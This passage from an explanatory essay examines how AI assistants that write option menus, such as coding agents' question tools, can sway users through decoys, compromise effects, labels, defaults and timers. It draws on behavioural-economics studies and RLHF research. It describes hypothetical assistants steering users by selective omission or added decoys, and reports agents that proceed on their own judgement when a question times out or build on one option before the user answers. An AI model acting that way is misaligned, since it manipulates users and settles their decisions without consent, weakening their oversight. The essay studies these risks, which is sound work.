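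Some of that sensitivity is reasonable, since an agent that has no information about a shopper's tastes should probably buy the product with the better rating. Sensitivity to page order is harder to defend. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

If the assistant reads about migration tools on their makers' websites, a "recommended" label could affect which plans it includes on the menu. The manager would never see the label or the plans excluded because of it. Even if she compared the remaining three perfectly, the label would have influenced her choice by limiting her options.

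### Menus that an assistant writes itself

None of these experiments measured whether an AI system that writes its own menu produces decoy or compromise effects in its users. The closest tests are the earlier ones with recommended flights and films, but in those the researchers chose the decoys and when to show them. An assistant working normally might list dominated plans often or hardly ever, and its plans might be unevenly spaced or differ in five ways instead of two.

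Researchers could test these effects directly by having an assistant write menus for people's real tasks, randomly removing or replacing one option before people see the menu, and comparing how often they choose each remaining option. If including a decoy raised a plan's true share from 50% to 53%, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is a large experiment for a laboratory but a small one for a company whose assistant asks millions of questions. The company would also need to track what happened after people chose, because a change in shares wouldn't show which menu led to better decisions.

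## Question menus in AI coding assistants

Programmers already choose from menus that an AI model has written. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, and it can call a tool named AskUserQuestion when it needs a decision from the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes both the questions and the options, and it can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each. Developers who build products on Claude control how the menu looks but can't add their own questions. Anthropic advises them to add an "Other" choice where users can type an answer.

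An assistant limited to four options often has to leave something out. From twelve workable plans, it could write 781 different menus of two to four options, even ignoring order. An "Other" box lets users enter a different answer, but only if they can think of an option that isn't on the menu.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar tool called request_user_input. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists it as an experimental feature that asks the user one to three short questions; the app can also allow a free-form answer. Cunningham's *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX* describes an update that let users pick an option with a number key and asked them to confirm if they had left questions unanswered.

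Some developers also want the model to recommend an option. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can reach through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. According to its *Ask user*, OpenClaw instructs the model to put the option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, includes no such instruction in the description of its question tool.

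### Three ways to store user data

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to build a booking site for a sports club with 300 members. The assistant stops to ask how the site should store the members' details. This invented menu follows OpenClaw's instructions:

| Option | Description |
|---|---|
| 1. Hosted database (Recommended) | Another company runs it and makes the backups. About $25 a month. |
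| 2. Single file on the site's server | Free and quick to set up. You make the backups. |
| 3. Database copied across three regions | Keeps working if a data centre fails. About $150 a month. |
| 4. Other | Type your own answer. |

The assistant has left out the club's existing membership system, which might save the club from keeping a second copy of its members' details. A developer can type that system under "Other", but one who doesn't remember it will pick from the three options listed. The assistant has also included a database copied across three regions, which a club of 300 people is unlikely to need.

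That third option puts the hosted database in the middle for both cost and reliability. If the assistant had offered a shared spreadsheet instead, the single file would be in the middle and the hosted database would be the most expensive option. Both menus would be accurate. None of the three options dominates another, but there is room for a fourth. A second hosted database at $30 a month with less frequent backups would be a decoy for the first.

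The hosted database is in the middle of the range but at the top of the list, which may weaken the advantage it gets from looking moderate. In an unplanned comparison by Trueblood and colleagues, a middle option seemed to gain most when it was also in the middle row.

### Which features are really defaults

The "(Recommended)" label is advice rather than a default, because it has no effect if the developer ignores the question. It could still sway her, as "best seller" labels swayed people in Cherep and colleagues' online shop. Listing an option first doesn't make it a default either, although people may read the first option more carefully or stop there.

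A highlighted answer is closer to a default. If the menu opens with the hosted database highlighted and the Enter key accepts it, a developer who presses Enter without moving the selection gets the hosted database. But she still has to press a key, so she is more like the Italian psychologists on the pension website than an employee enrolled automatically, and the effect is probably weaker than with automatic enrollment.

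A timer creates a default because it can settle a question that the user has never seen. By early July 2026, Claude Code was continuing on its own when a question went unanswered for a minute. Aident's *Claude Code AskUserQuestion Frozen?* quotes the message users saw, "No response after 60s - continued without an answer". According to nocode.tech, the release notes didn't mention the change, and a complaint a user filed on 2 July received 384 thumbs-ups.

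Anthropic then made waiting the default again and the timer optional. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs, and agreed that the timer should have been optional from the start. He hadn't intended the tool as a safety gate but realised that some users were treating it as one. Others replied that the blocking was a real problem. One had left Claude to work for hours and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question.

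The tools now differ in what happens when a question goes unanswered:

| Tool and setting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, normal setting | The question stays open |
| Claude Code, optional timer | After 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, Claude Code submits any options the user had already selected |
| OpenClaw | After 15 minutes, unless the agent has set a different limit, the agent learns that there was no answer and uses its best judgement |

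If a developer answers two of four questions and then leaves, Anthropic's optional timer submits those two answers, and Claude presumably settles the other two itself. When time runs out in OpenClaw, the agent receives no option from the menu, but it has just recommended the hosted database to the developer, so its best judgement will probably favour that option. The label and the timer together make the hosted database the default, although neither would do so alone. The agent can also set the time limit, from 30 seconds to an hour, which gives it some control over how likely the default is to apply.

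It is less clear how Codex's timer works. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide on Aident's website, reported in July that the model could attach an optional time limit called autoResolutionMs to a question, and that Codex would answer for itself after 60 seconds. According to Mercer's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the app showing the question may resolve it when the time runs out. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes a test version from September in which new questions show a countdown that stops when the user opens them. Neither source explains what the model receives if the countdown reaches zero. The default is a listed option if the model receives one, or whatever the model decides next if it receives an empty reply.

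Even a recorded answer may not reflect a decision. In replies to Thariq, several Claude Code users complained that clicking on the terminal window to bring it to the front had selected an option. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, described a different fault in a report titled *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. While the user was still typing answers, the agent received a message that the user had skipped the questions. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common such faults are. But an agent that receives the same message for a deliberate skip and an expired timer can't tell whether the user chose to leave the decision to it or was still thinking.

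### How closely these menus match the experiments

The decoy effect depends on people not having a firm preference, and developers often don't have one about the questions a coding assistant asks. A developer who feels strongly about databases has probably said so in her original request, so the assistant's questions will tend to be about things she has no strong opinion on or hasn't considered.

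A small study of an assistant that asks many more questions than usual provides some support for this. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers try the assistant, and nine said it raised considerations they had not thought of. But six came across questions that matched ideas they already had, and a menu should have less influence over their answers to those questions.

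A decoy also has to be visibly worse than the target, which is less likely on the storage menu than in a laboratory table because the descriptions cover different things. The first mentions who runs the database, the second how quick it is to set up, and the third what happens when a data centre fails, so a developer would struggle to tell whether one option beat another on every point. A decoy would probably do little here, as in Frederick and colleagues' tests without numbers, but it could do more if the assistant listed monthly cost, set-up time and hours between backups in columns.

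Developers can also turn on previews, and Claude then adds a mock-up to each option when a visual comparison would help, such as a choice between page layouts or colour schemes. In the experiments, decoys had little effect when options were shown as pictures, so adding a poor layout would probably do less to steer users toward a similar but better one than adding a poor option described in numbers would.

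Verbal descriptions give no such protection against the compromise effect. The 2016 meta-analysis suggests that the storage menu's mostly verbal descriptions and practical purpose should make the middle option more attractive, while its trade-off between price and quality should make it less so. The options are also unevenly spaced, at $0, $25 and $150 a month, so the research gives no good basis for predicting how strongly the developer will favour the middle one.

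Changing the answer takes almost no effort while the question is open. In the version of Codex that Vaughan describes, pressing an option's number submits it at once, so highlighting an option would save the user very little. Inertia is therefore unlikely to explain much of what people choose from an open menu like this. Typing an answer under "Other" takes longer, which gives every listed option a small advantage over anything the assistant left out.

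Changing the answer afterwards can be much harder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can go back to the earlier code. Restoring the code won't move members' details out of a hosted database once the club has started using it.

The September version of Codex keeps working while it waits for answers to its questions. This does no harm if it works on parts of the site that don't depend on the answer. But if it needs somewhere to store data in the meantime and builds on the hosted database, switching to another option would require redoing more work with every hour that passes. A developer who opened the question three hours later would see three options that looked equally available, even though the agent had already spent three hours building on one of them. If she knew that, she would have a good reason to pick the hosted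 database, but the agent would learn little from her answer about which option she would have preferred at the start.

### How developers respond

The best recent evidence on how carefully developers answer their agents comes from approval prompts, a simpler kind of menu where the user approves or rejects a single action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

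Developers who reviewed code closely were not clearly more careful about these prompts. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. With only about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

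Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The storage menu has nothing comparable, because it describes each option in a sentence and doesn't show the code that would follow.

These are volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour, and approval prompts differ from question menus in ways that could matter. An approval prompt interrupts an agent that has already chosen an action, and the same prompt may come up many times a day. Of the developers surveyed, 57% wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Only 27% usually kept the AI model their tool selected, while 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Like the British employees in the savings records, developers seem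 to change a default when they have a view on the subject.

The study by Kasibatla and colleagues is closer to a test of question menus, though it compared two whole tools, Aporia and Claude Code, which used the same model. Each of the 14 programmers spent 25 minutes with each tool, adding a different feature each time to a website for managing conference papers. Aporia asks many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site should hide reviewers' names from authors, and gives an argument for each answer. Programmers can add a comment, and their decisions stay on a list that they can edit.

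Programmers made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described how their feature behaved. On average, 12.1% of the rules they described were wrong with Claude Code and 4.7% with Aporia, a 61% reduction. After accounting for the task and the order of the tools in a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 79% reduction, with a 95% interval from 45% to 92%.

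The questions probably explain only part of the result, because Aporia also kept the list of decisions and wrote tests for each one. Several programmers used the list to check what they had agreed to. This may be why the result looks better than in Zheng and colleagues' shopping and travel tasks, where answering questions did not help people find errors. There was still a slight sign of the same risk with Aporia. One programmer said "I trust this process" because the questions kept matching what they already thought appropriate.

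Yes-or-no questions have no middle option and no room for a decoy, but the assistant still decides what to ask about. Kasibatla and colleagues illustrate this with an invented programmer who wants to control who can see each paper's details. A conventional assistant writes a long plan that hides reviewers' names from authors, and he accepts it without noticing that reviewers can still see authors' names. When Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names, he remembers that he wants authors' names hidden too, and he adds that in a comment. The conventional assistant's choice was a default, even without a menu, because it took effect when he did nothing to change it.

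Neither study measured how often people choose the option that an assistant recommends, and that figure would be hard to interpret without an experiment. If 80% of developers chose the hosted database when it had the label, and 72% would have chosen it anyway, the label would account for only 8 percentage points. Under instructions like OpenClaw's, the recommended option also comes first, so ordinary records would mix the effects of the label, the option's position and the quality of the advice. A company could separate these effects by removing the label from some menus at random and, independently, shuffling the options.

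## Choosing a menu and correcting for its pull

An assistant can correct for menu effects when it writes the menu, when it interprets the answer, or both. Correcting while interpreting the answer is difficult because the assistant can't tell from a single choice how much the menu influenced it. To estimate that, it needs answers from similar people who saw different menus.

Choices are still worth collecting, since people often struggle to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. When the agent saw only a person's choices, it predicted 74% of that person's decisions on 13 new pairs. When it saw only the instructions, it predicted 71%, and it needed only two past choices to match that accuracy. The gap is small,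 and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of people. Each menu also had only two options, so none could contain a decoy or a middle option.

### Assuming that the menu had no effect

Suppose a group of principals is indifferent between plans A and B, and splits evenly when it sees only those two. The assistant adds a decoy for B, and now 35% choose A, 60% choose B and 5% choose the decoy. If the assistant uses the multinomial logit model, which assumes IIA, it will calculate the difference in utility between B and A as

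ln(60/35) ≈ 0.54.

That would mean 63% of people choose B from a menu of only A and B, when the true figure is 50%. More answers to the same menu will only make the assistant more certain of the wrong number.

*DeepHalo* (2026) describes a choice model that drops this assumption. It lets an option's utility rise when a particular inferior option is present (a decoy effect) or when two extreme options are (a compromise effect). Under such a model, the answers fit equally well if A and B are tied and the decoy adds the whole 0.54, if people prefer B by 0.54 and the decoy adds nothing, or if they prefer B by 0.30 and the decoy adds 0.24. To tell these apart, the assistant needs answers to a second menu, ideally A and B alone. A menu with a decoy for A would also work if the two decoys are equally strong. If A and B are tied, that menu would give −0.54, and the average of the two menus would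 be zero.

### Near-copies and learning from feedback

AI developers already train their systems on people's choices from menus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the best of several AI responses, and a reward model learns to give responses scores that predict those picks. The developer then tunes the AI system to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model usually assumes IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under this assumption, training can produce a system that does the opposite of what most people want.

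In their example, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another. A menu contains two nearly identical responses of the first kind and one of the second. People who like the first kind split evenly between the two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA scores the second kind higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29. With one response of each kind on the menu, it would score the first kind higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. As with the red and blue buses, the ranking reverses even though nobody made a mistake or fell for a decoy.

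Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result under simplified assumptions. Suppose that each menu contains *n* randomly drawn responses, at least three, and that a fraction *ζ* of all responses are of the popular kind. With enough data, the system will end up producing only the unpopular kind if the share of people who like the popular kind is below

(*ζ* − *ζ*ⁿ) / (1 − *ζ*ⁿ − (1 − *ζ*)ⁿ).

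For menus of three, this simplifies to (1 + *ζ*)/3. If 80% of the responses are of the popular kind, the threshold is 60% for menus of three and 66% for menus of four. The threshold rises with *ζ*, so training is more likely to turn a system away from popular responses if it already produces mostly those.

The experiment used answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and was told to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the reward model identified the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. With three GPT-4 answers instead of one, it did worse than guessing, because those three split 70% of the picks, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got about 30%. The experiment used no human annotators and only one question, but the arithmetic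 would be the same for any annotators who split their picks this way. An assistant that usually listed two slow migration plans and one fast one could wrongly learn that its principals prefer fast migrations.

Asking only about pairs prevents that mistake, but near-copies can still distort the results, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show. When tastes differ, the standard method ranks options by how often they win on average against all the others in the data. The ranking therefore depends on which other options the data include. Here is an invented example with three plans:

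| Comparison | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 40% |
| Against C | 50% | 65% |
| Average against both rivals | 55% | 52.5% |
| Average after adding a near-copy of C | 53% | 57% |

Adding the near-copy puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. If C and its copy each counted half, the averages would return to 55% for A and 52.5% for B. In a test with AI-written answers and AI annotators, near-copies affected the learned scores much less under this method. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. RLHF switched its choice from one option to the other when a third was added, while an alternative voting rule kept its original choice.

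According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise answers can't reveal how a population divides into groups with different tastes, and only rankings of three or more options can. So a company that wanted to know whether its managers fall into two such groups would have to use longer menus and deal with the effects those menus have on choices.

### Recovering preferences when there is a default

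Suppose half of all principals keep whatever the assistant preselects. The other half choose for themselves, and 40% of them prefer X to Y. Assume for now that the first half have the same tastes. When the assistant preselects X, 70% of principals end up with it (the 50% who keep any default and the 20% who choose X themselves). When it preselects Y, only 20% end up with X. An assistant that always preselected X would greatly overestimate X's popularity.

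If the assistant varies the default at random, it can work out what share of people keep any default and what share of the rest prefer X. The first is the 70% who chose X when it was the default minus the 20% who chose X when Y was the default, or 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. That 20% all come from the half who choose for themselves, so 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 of that half prefer X.

Goldin and Reck set out the general method in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), which they published as a journal article in 2020. Call the share choosing X *p*₁ when X is the default and *p*₀ when Y is. Among people who would choose the same option under either default, the share who prefer X is

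*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + 1 − *p*₁).

The method relies on the people who reject a default, because their choices can't come from inertia. It needs four assumptions, and an AI assistant could easily break the first two. The first is that the default doesn't change what people want, which fails if the manager reasonably treats the preselected plan as expert advice. The second is that the default is unrelated to people's tastes, which fails if the assistant preselects whatever it predicts each person wants. If its predictions were perfect, everyone would keep the default, but everyone would also keep it if nobody read the question. To tell these cases apart, the assistant would have to give some people a default it expected them to like less.

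The method also assumes that people who choose the same option under both defaults prefer it. If the manager misunderstands what "offline" means, she may make the same mistake under either default. Finally, the method assumes that nobody chooses an option only because it isn't the default.

In the example, the assistant can also work out how much to trust one manager's answer. Before asking, it should assume a 40% chance that she prefers X. If X is the default and she keeps it, that chance rises only to 57%, because out of every 100 people, 70 end up with X and only 40 of those prefer it. If she changes the default to Y, the assistant can be confident that she prefers Y.

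### When the people who keep defaults want something different

The 40% comes entirely from people who choose for themselves. If those who keep the default have different tastes, it could be far from the share for everyone:

| Share preferring X among people who keep any default | Share preferring X among all principals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

All four cases produce the same answers, with 70% choosing X under one default and 20% under the other. The assistant can conclude only that between 20% and 70% of people prefer X. If some people deliberately choose against defaults, the range widens to between 0% and 90%.

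Goldin and Reck applied the method to the health services firm that Madrian and Shea had studied. Participation was 49% without automatic enrolment and 86% with it, which implies that the default made no difference to 63% of employees and that 78% of that group wanted to participate. Using Madrian and Shea's like-for-like figure of 37% instead of 49% would lower the 78% to about 73%.

Demographic groups that the default affected less were also keener on the plan, which suggests that employees it affected more wanted the plan less. Goldin and Reck compared people of the same pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 71% of employees who followed the default wanted to participate. The estimate fell to 56% when they instead assumed that people reject a default only if enough is at stake for them. The two estimates for the whole firm were closer, at 75% and 69%. A company could therefore be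 fairly sure that most of its employees want to save, but still know little about the preferences of those its default affects most.

An assistant could learn more by changing how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, perhaps by giving some of them more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether a company may use their data. Of 100 customers, 75 choose the same way whatever the default, and 40 of those 75 want to share their data. When conditions improve, 95 choose consistently, and 45 of them want to share. So 5 of the 20 additional people (25%) want to share, compared with 53% of the original 75. The assistant could try something similar by asking managers some of its questions, chosen at random, at quieter times.

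### Which plans to leave out

These corrections need many principals and some randomly varied menus, so an assistant with one manager and one migration has to rely mainly on writing a good menu.

Leaving out dominated plans usually does little harm, because nobody who cares only about the listed attributes should want one. Teppan and Felfernig proposed in 2012 that recommender systems should go further by identifying and minimising decoy effects on a page of results. But a plan may look dominated only because the assistant hasn't listed what makes it attractive. For example, the fourteen-day plan with three hours offline might be the only one the company's own staff could run. The assistant should check for unlisted advantages before removing a plan, and add any that matter to the menu.

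A strict dominance test will also miss plans that work almost like decoys. A fourteen-day plan with 1 hour 55 minutes offline isn't dominated by the ten-day plan with two hours offline, but few people would wait four more days to save five minutes. The assistant could remove plans whose only advantages are trivial, although it then has to decide what counts as trivial. It should also merge near-identical plans, because they can split support for a popular option.

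Listing the rejected plans under the menu would be more transparent, but Simonson's calculator experiment suggests that even unavailable options can affect choices. A link to the full list is a reasonable alternative, because the manager can check what the assistant left out without having to look at every weak plan while she decides.

After removing decoys, the assistant still has to decide where the range should start and end. It could follow a fixed rule, such as showing the fastest plan, the plan with the least time offline, and the one closest to halfway between them. The middle plan may still benefit from its position, but the assistant can't choose the endpoints to favour a particular plan, and anyone can check whether it followed the rule. But the extremes may be useless. If the company can't wait thirty days, the thirty-day plan only takes up space and makes the others look fast.

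The assistant would do better to ask the manager for firm limits first. If she says the work must finish within two weeks and the records can't be offline for more than six hours, the assistant can apply its rule to the plans that remain. Telling her where those plans fall among all twelve would also help if she treats the middle plan as a guide to what companies usually need. This probably won't remove the compromise effect completely, since Simonson and Tversky found the effect even after people had studied a wider range of cameras.

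### When to ask and when to preselect

Requiring an answer takes everyone's time, while a default harms people who want something else but don't change it. Suppose a principal spends $10 worth of time working out an answer, and ending up with the wrong one costs $60. Making a hundred principals choose costs $1,000 if they all choose well. If 90 of them want the same answer, preselecting it costs at most 10 × $60 = $600. If only 60 want it, preselecting it could cost 40 × $60 = $2,400. If nobody changes the default, asking costs less when more than one in six people want something else.

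Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, built a model that adds procrastination. An employee with the wrong savings rate loses something every period, and the effort needed to change it varies, so waiting for a convenient moment can be sensible. Someone who gives today's effort too much weight will wait too long. People far from the default lose so much by waiting that they act immediately, and people very close to it have little to lose. Those in between can do worst, because the default costs them a fair amount but never quite enough to make them act. The best policy depends on how much people's wishes vary and how much they procrastinate:

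| Wishes | Procrastination | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Mild | A default in the middle of what people want |
| Varied | Mild | A default near one end, so that people far from it change it quickly |
| Varied | Strong | An active choice |

If procrastination is strong enough, requiring a choice is best even when wishes vary only a little.

Carroll and colleagues' main evidence that active choice works is the American employer whose participation fell by 28 points when it stopped requiring a choice. While the choice was required, only about 5% of new employees failed to return the form, although there was no penalty for ignoring it. Their savings rates didn't look more erratic than the rates people eventually chose without a deadline. The firm changed other parts of the plan when it dropped the requirement, but they believe those changes made participation more attractive, so the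 true effect may have been larger.

In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck find that whether to require a choice depends on why people keep defaults. If people keep a default because changing it takes real effort, requiring a choice imposes that effort on everyone, and it is better to pick a default that few will want to change. If they keep it by mistake, an active choice can help them. Researchers often can't tell which reason applies from the choices alone. For the manager, much of the effort is real, because she would have to find out how each plan affects her customers.

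Carroll and colleagues note that when defaults are tailored to individuals, their results apply to the differences that remain among people who get the same default. If the assistant can predict most of what the manager wants, a default becomes more attractive and an active choice less so. However, the better the assistant fits the default to each person, the harder it is to learn from their answers.

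The assistant can ask the user to choose one part of a decision and set a default for another. Carroll and colleagues suggest requiring employees to choose how much they save but giving them a default investment, since employees know more about how much to save than about how to invest it. The assistant could likewise ask the manager how long the records may be offline and preselect the backup format.

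When the system does preselect an option, the most popular one is a reasonable starting point. Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell, in *Optimal Default Options*, show that minimising a weighted count of the people who opt out of the default is approximately best when whoever sets the default agrees with the choosers about the activity's value. But popularity is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than another.

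Suppose 70 of 100 managers want the assistant to delete the old copy of their records after the migration, and 30 want to keep it. Keeping an unwanted copy costs $5 in storage, while deleting a wanted one costs $1,000. If nobody changed the default, deleting the copies would cost $30,000 and keeping them would cost $350. Asking every manager, at $10 each, would cost $1,000. The assistant should keep the copy by default, even though most managers want it deleted, because they can easily delete it later.

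### Ways to reject the menu

A menu should always let people say that none of the options suits them. If a company can't accept any downtime during the day but its manager has to pick one of three daytime plans, the choice will look like consent. People who know only that the listed plans are wrong have nothing to type in a box for another answer, so they need a simple "none of these" option. The assistant can then ask what the problem is.

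"No preference, you decide" should be its own option, because it is a different answer from choosing one of the plans. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed how people answered. Without such an option, the assistant can't distinguish a manager who wants the ten-day plan from one who picked it to get back to work. With it, some people who would have given the question useful thought will skip it. That is probably acceptable for the backup format, but the assistant may need to insist on an answer about eight hours offline.

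AI developers have published general rules against steering users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

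An assistant with no agenda still has to leave out nine of twelve plans, so a ban on pursuing an agenda doesn't tell it which plans to show. The disclosure test is more helpful, because an assistant can easily tell the manager that it picked the endpoints by a fixed rule, but it would be awkward to tell her that it added the fourteen-day plan to make the ten-day one look better. The test won't catch an accidental decoy, though, because the assistant may not know that it is influencing her.

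### When the principal cannot judge the options

So far, the manager has had preferences that a bad menu could distort. On some technical questions, such as which of three backup formats to use, she may have no preference and no way to form one. Menu effects are likely to be strong in these cases because she has little besides the menu to base her choice on.

One view is that the assistant's selection is then the most useful help she can get. Carroll and colleagues argue that defaults suit decisions in which people have little expertise. They point to the firm Madrian and Shea studied, which began enrolling new hires automatically with a default fund and a default savings rate. Employees it hadn't enrolled this way then moved their investments towards the default fund, but they didn't move their savings rates towards the default rate. So they seem to have taken only the investment default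 as advice.

Requiring a choice can do harm when people choose badly. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 principals want the same answer, requiring a choice cost $1,000 and the default cost up to $2,400. If 30 of the 100 choose the wrong answer for themselves, requiring a choice costs $1,000 + 30 × $60 = $2,800, more than the default. Refusing to guide the manager would still influence her, because even an unlabelled list has an order and two ends. In the wildfire game, a shortlist led to better results than a free choice.

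The opposing view is that her answer gives her very little independent control. If she would approve almost any plan that the assistant put first, her approval is little evidence that the plan is good. Zheng and colleagues found that, after answering questions, people accepted 76% of correct recommendations and 52% of flawed ones, which gives a rough idea of how weak this evidence can be. At those rates, if 80% of an assistant's recommendations are sound, an approval raises the chance that a particular one is sound only to 85%. A manager who can't assess a backup format would probably do worse than those participants, who had the requirements in front of them.

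Her explanation might not add much. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wenbin Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times for each person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and their explanations were about as long as genuine ones. They were judging unfamiliar text with nothing at stake, so a manager would be more likely to notice if someone swapped a one-day plan for a ten-day one, but she might not notice a swap between two backup formats. A page that repeats her choice and asks her to confirm it would therefore be a weak safeguard.

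Asking the same question twice, or with the options in a different order, can show whether she has a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks like these for the people whose answers train AI systems. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that much of the data doesn't reflect people's real values. But the raters they removed may also have had different values, and Goldin and Reck face the same difficulty with people who keep defaults. Consistency is also an imperfect test because someone who always picks the first "secure" option may be applying a stable idea of security that has little to do with the threats her company faces.

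A good record of advice doesn't guarantee that an AI system's next recommendation will suit the user either. In *Choice via AI* (2026), Kops and Tsakas model a system that recommends its favourite option but may misread what is on the menu. They prove that its recommendations can all match what a person wants even though its ranking of the options differs from hers. For example, it might keep recommending her favourite plan only because it has overlooked another that it would rank higher. The manager could therefore be wrong to trust the system's choice of backup format because its advice on downtime has always suited her.

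These two views are compatible, since a good shortlist can improve the outcome even if the manager's approval doesn't show that the shortlist is good. The assistant should still help her choose, but it should record her answer as permission to use its judgement, not as evidence that she prefers that format or as a basis for predicting what she will want next time.

The assistant can give her more control by asking about consequences she understands. She may not know which backup format is best, but she can say how much recent work the company could tolerate losing and how quickly it would need its records back. The assistant then has to find a format that meets those requirements, and someone with the right expertise can check whether it did. Menu effects can still influence her answers, especially if the assistant offers options such as one hour, one day and one week. But she can judge those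 options partly from her own knowledge, and the assistant could let her type a number before showing her any.

The company could also test how much control she has. In a rehearsal she has agreed to, the assistant could occasionally propose a plan that breaks one of her requirements, such as taking the records offline on the last day of the month. If she approves those plans about as often as sound ones, her approval isn't protecting her customers, and someone else needs to check the plan before the migration begins.
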